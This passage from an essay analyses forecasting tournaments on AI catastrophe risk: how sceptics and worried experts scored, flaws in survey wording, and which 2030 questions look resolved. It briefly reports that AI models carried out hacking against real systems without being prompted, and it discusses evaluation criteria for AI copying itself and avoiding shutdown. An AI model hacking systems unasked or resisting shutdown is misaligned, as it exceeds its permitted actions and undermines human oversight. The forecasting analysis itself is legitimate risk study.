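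Near-term accuracy might still turn out to be a good guide to judgement about AI risk, because 38 questions is a small sample and few of them were about AI. A deeper problem is that such questions reward predicting continuity. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Someone who always predicts continuity will build up an excellent record in ordinary years, but that record is very weak evidence of whether they would notice that AI was about to break the pattern, which is what the dispute over catastrophe is about.

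More frequent questions about AI would help. The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys technical and non-technical experts about AI, so their forecasting records should accumulate faster. Repeated surveys can also show whether people change their forecasts after a surprise, which a single tournament can't. But LEAP has had wording problems too. One question had respondents choose among descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, with no "none of these" option. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had to pick it anyway, and would seem to expect more progress than they did.

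### Which 2030 questions already look decided?

At least one of the questions from 2023 looks settled. It was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from either David Hilbert's 1900 list or the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. A panel still has to agree that prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of the solution, but Alpöge's account of Claude's part in the proof makes the panel's agreement likely.

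The sceptics had given this a median probability of 20% and the worried experts 10%, so the result slightly favours the sceptics as forecasters. It should barely change either group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The median sceptic had put that risk at 0.12% if this happened by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't, while the median worried expert had put it at 20% and about 24% respectively. By their own estimates, the worried experts should now be a little calmer. Many of them probably aren't, because the question covered only whether AI would do this by 2030, and AI did it three years before the deadline.

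Two more questions will probably be answered "no". If the American economy has grown by about 2.5% a year since 2023, it would need to grow by about 5% a year until 2030 to reach the average of 4%. And global corporate investment in AI would have to collapse to a quarter of its 2021 level, a fall that the worried experts had thought would be fairly good news.

The METR question is harder to judge. The models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network have some of the skills an AI would need to spread and survive, but a "yes" requires an evaluator to conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Another open question is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an expensive system because it has sought power. Unprompted hacking counts as seeking power under the rules, and Claude models have already directed exploits at real systems,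 but a "yes" also requires the developer to respond in that way.

Some of these answers will be more useful than others for judging who forecasts better. If METR finds nothing by 2030, the likelihood ratio will favour the sceptics by only 0.99 / 0.75, or about 1.3. The groups differed most over whether the American government would require tests before AI systems are released. The worried experts gave this a median probability of 80%, and the sceptics gave it 10%. A "yes" would favour the worried experts by 8 to 1, and a "no" would favour the sceptics by 4.5 to 1. But this was one of the questions whose answers wouldn't change either group's median forecast of catastrophe, so the other side can fairly doubt that good judgement about American politics is evidence of good judgement about extinction.
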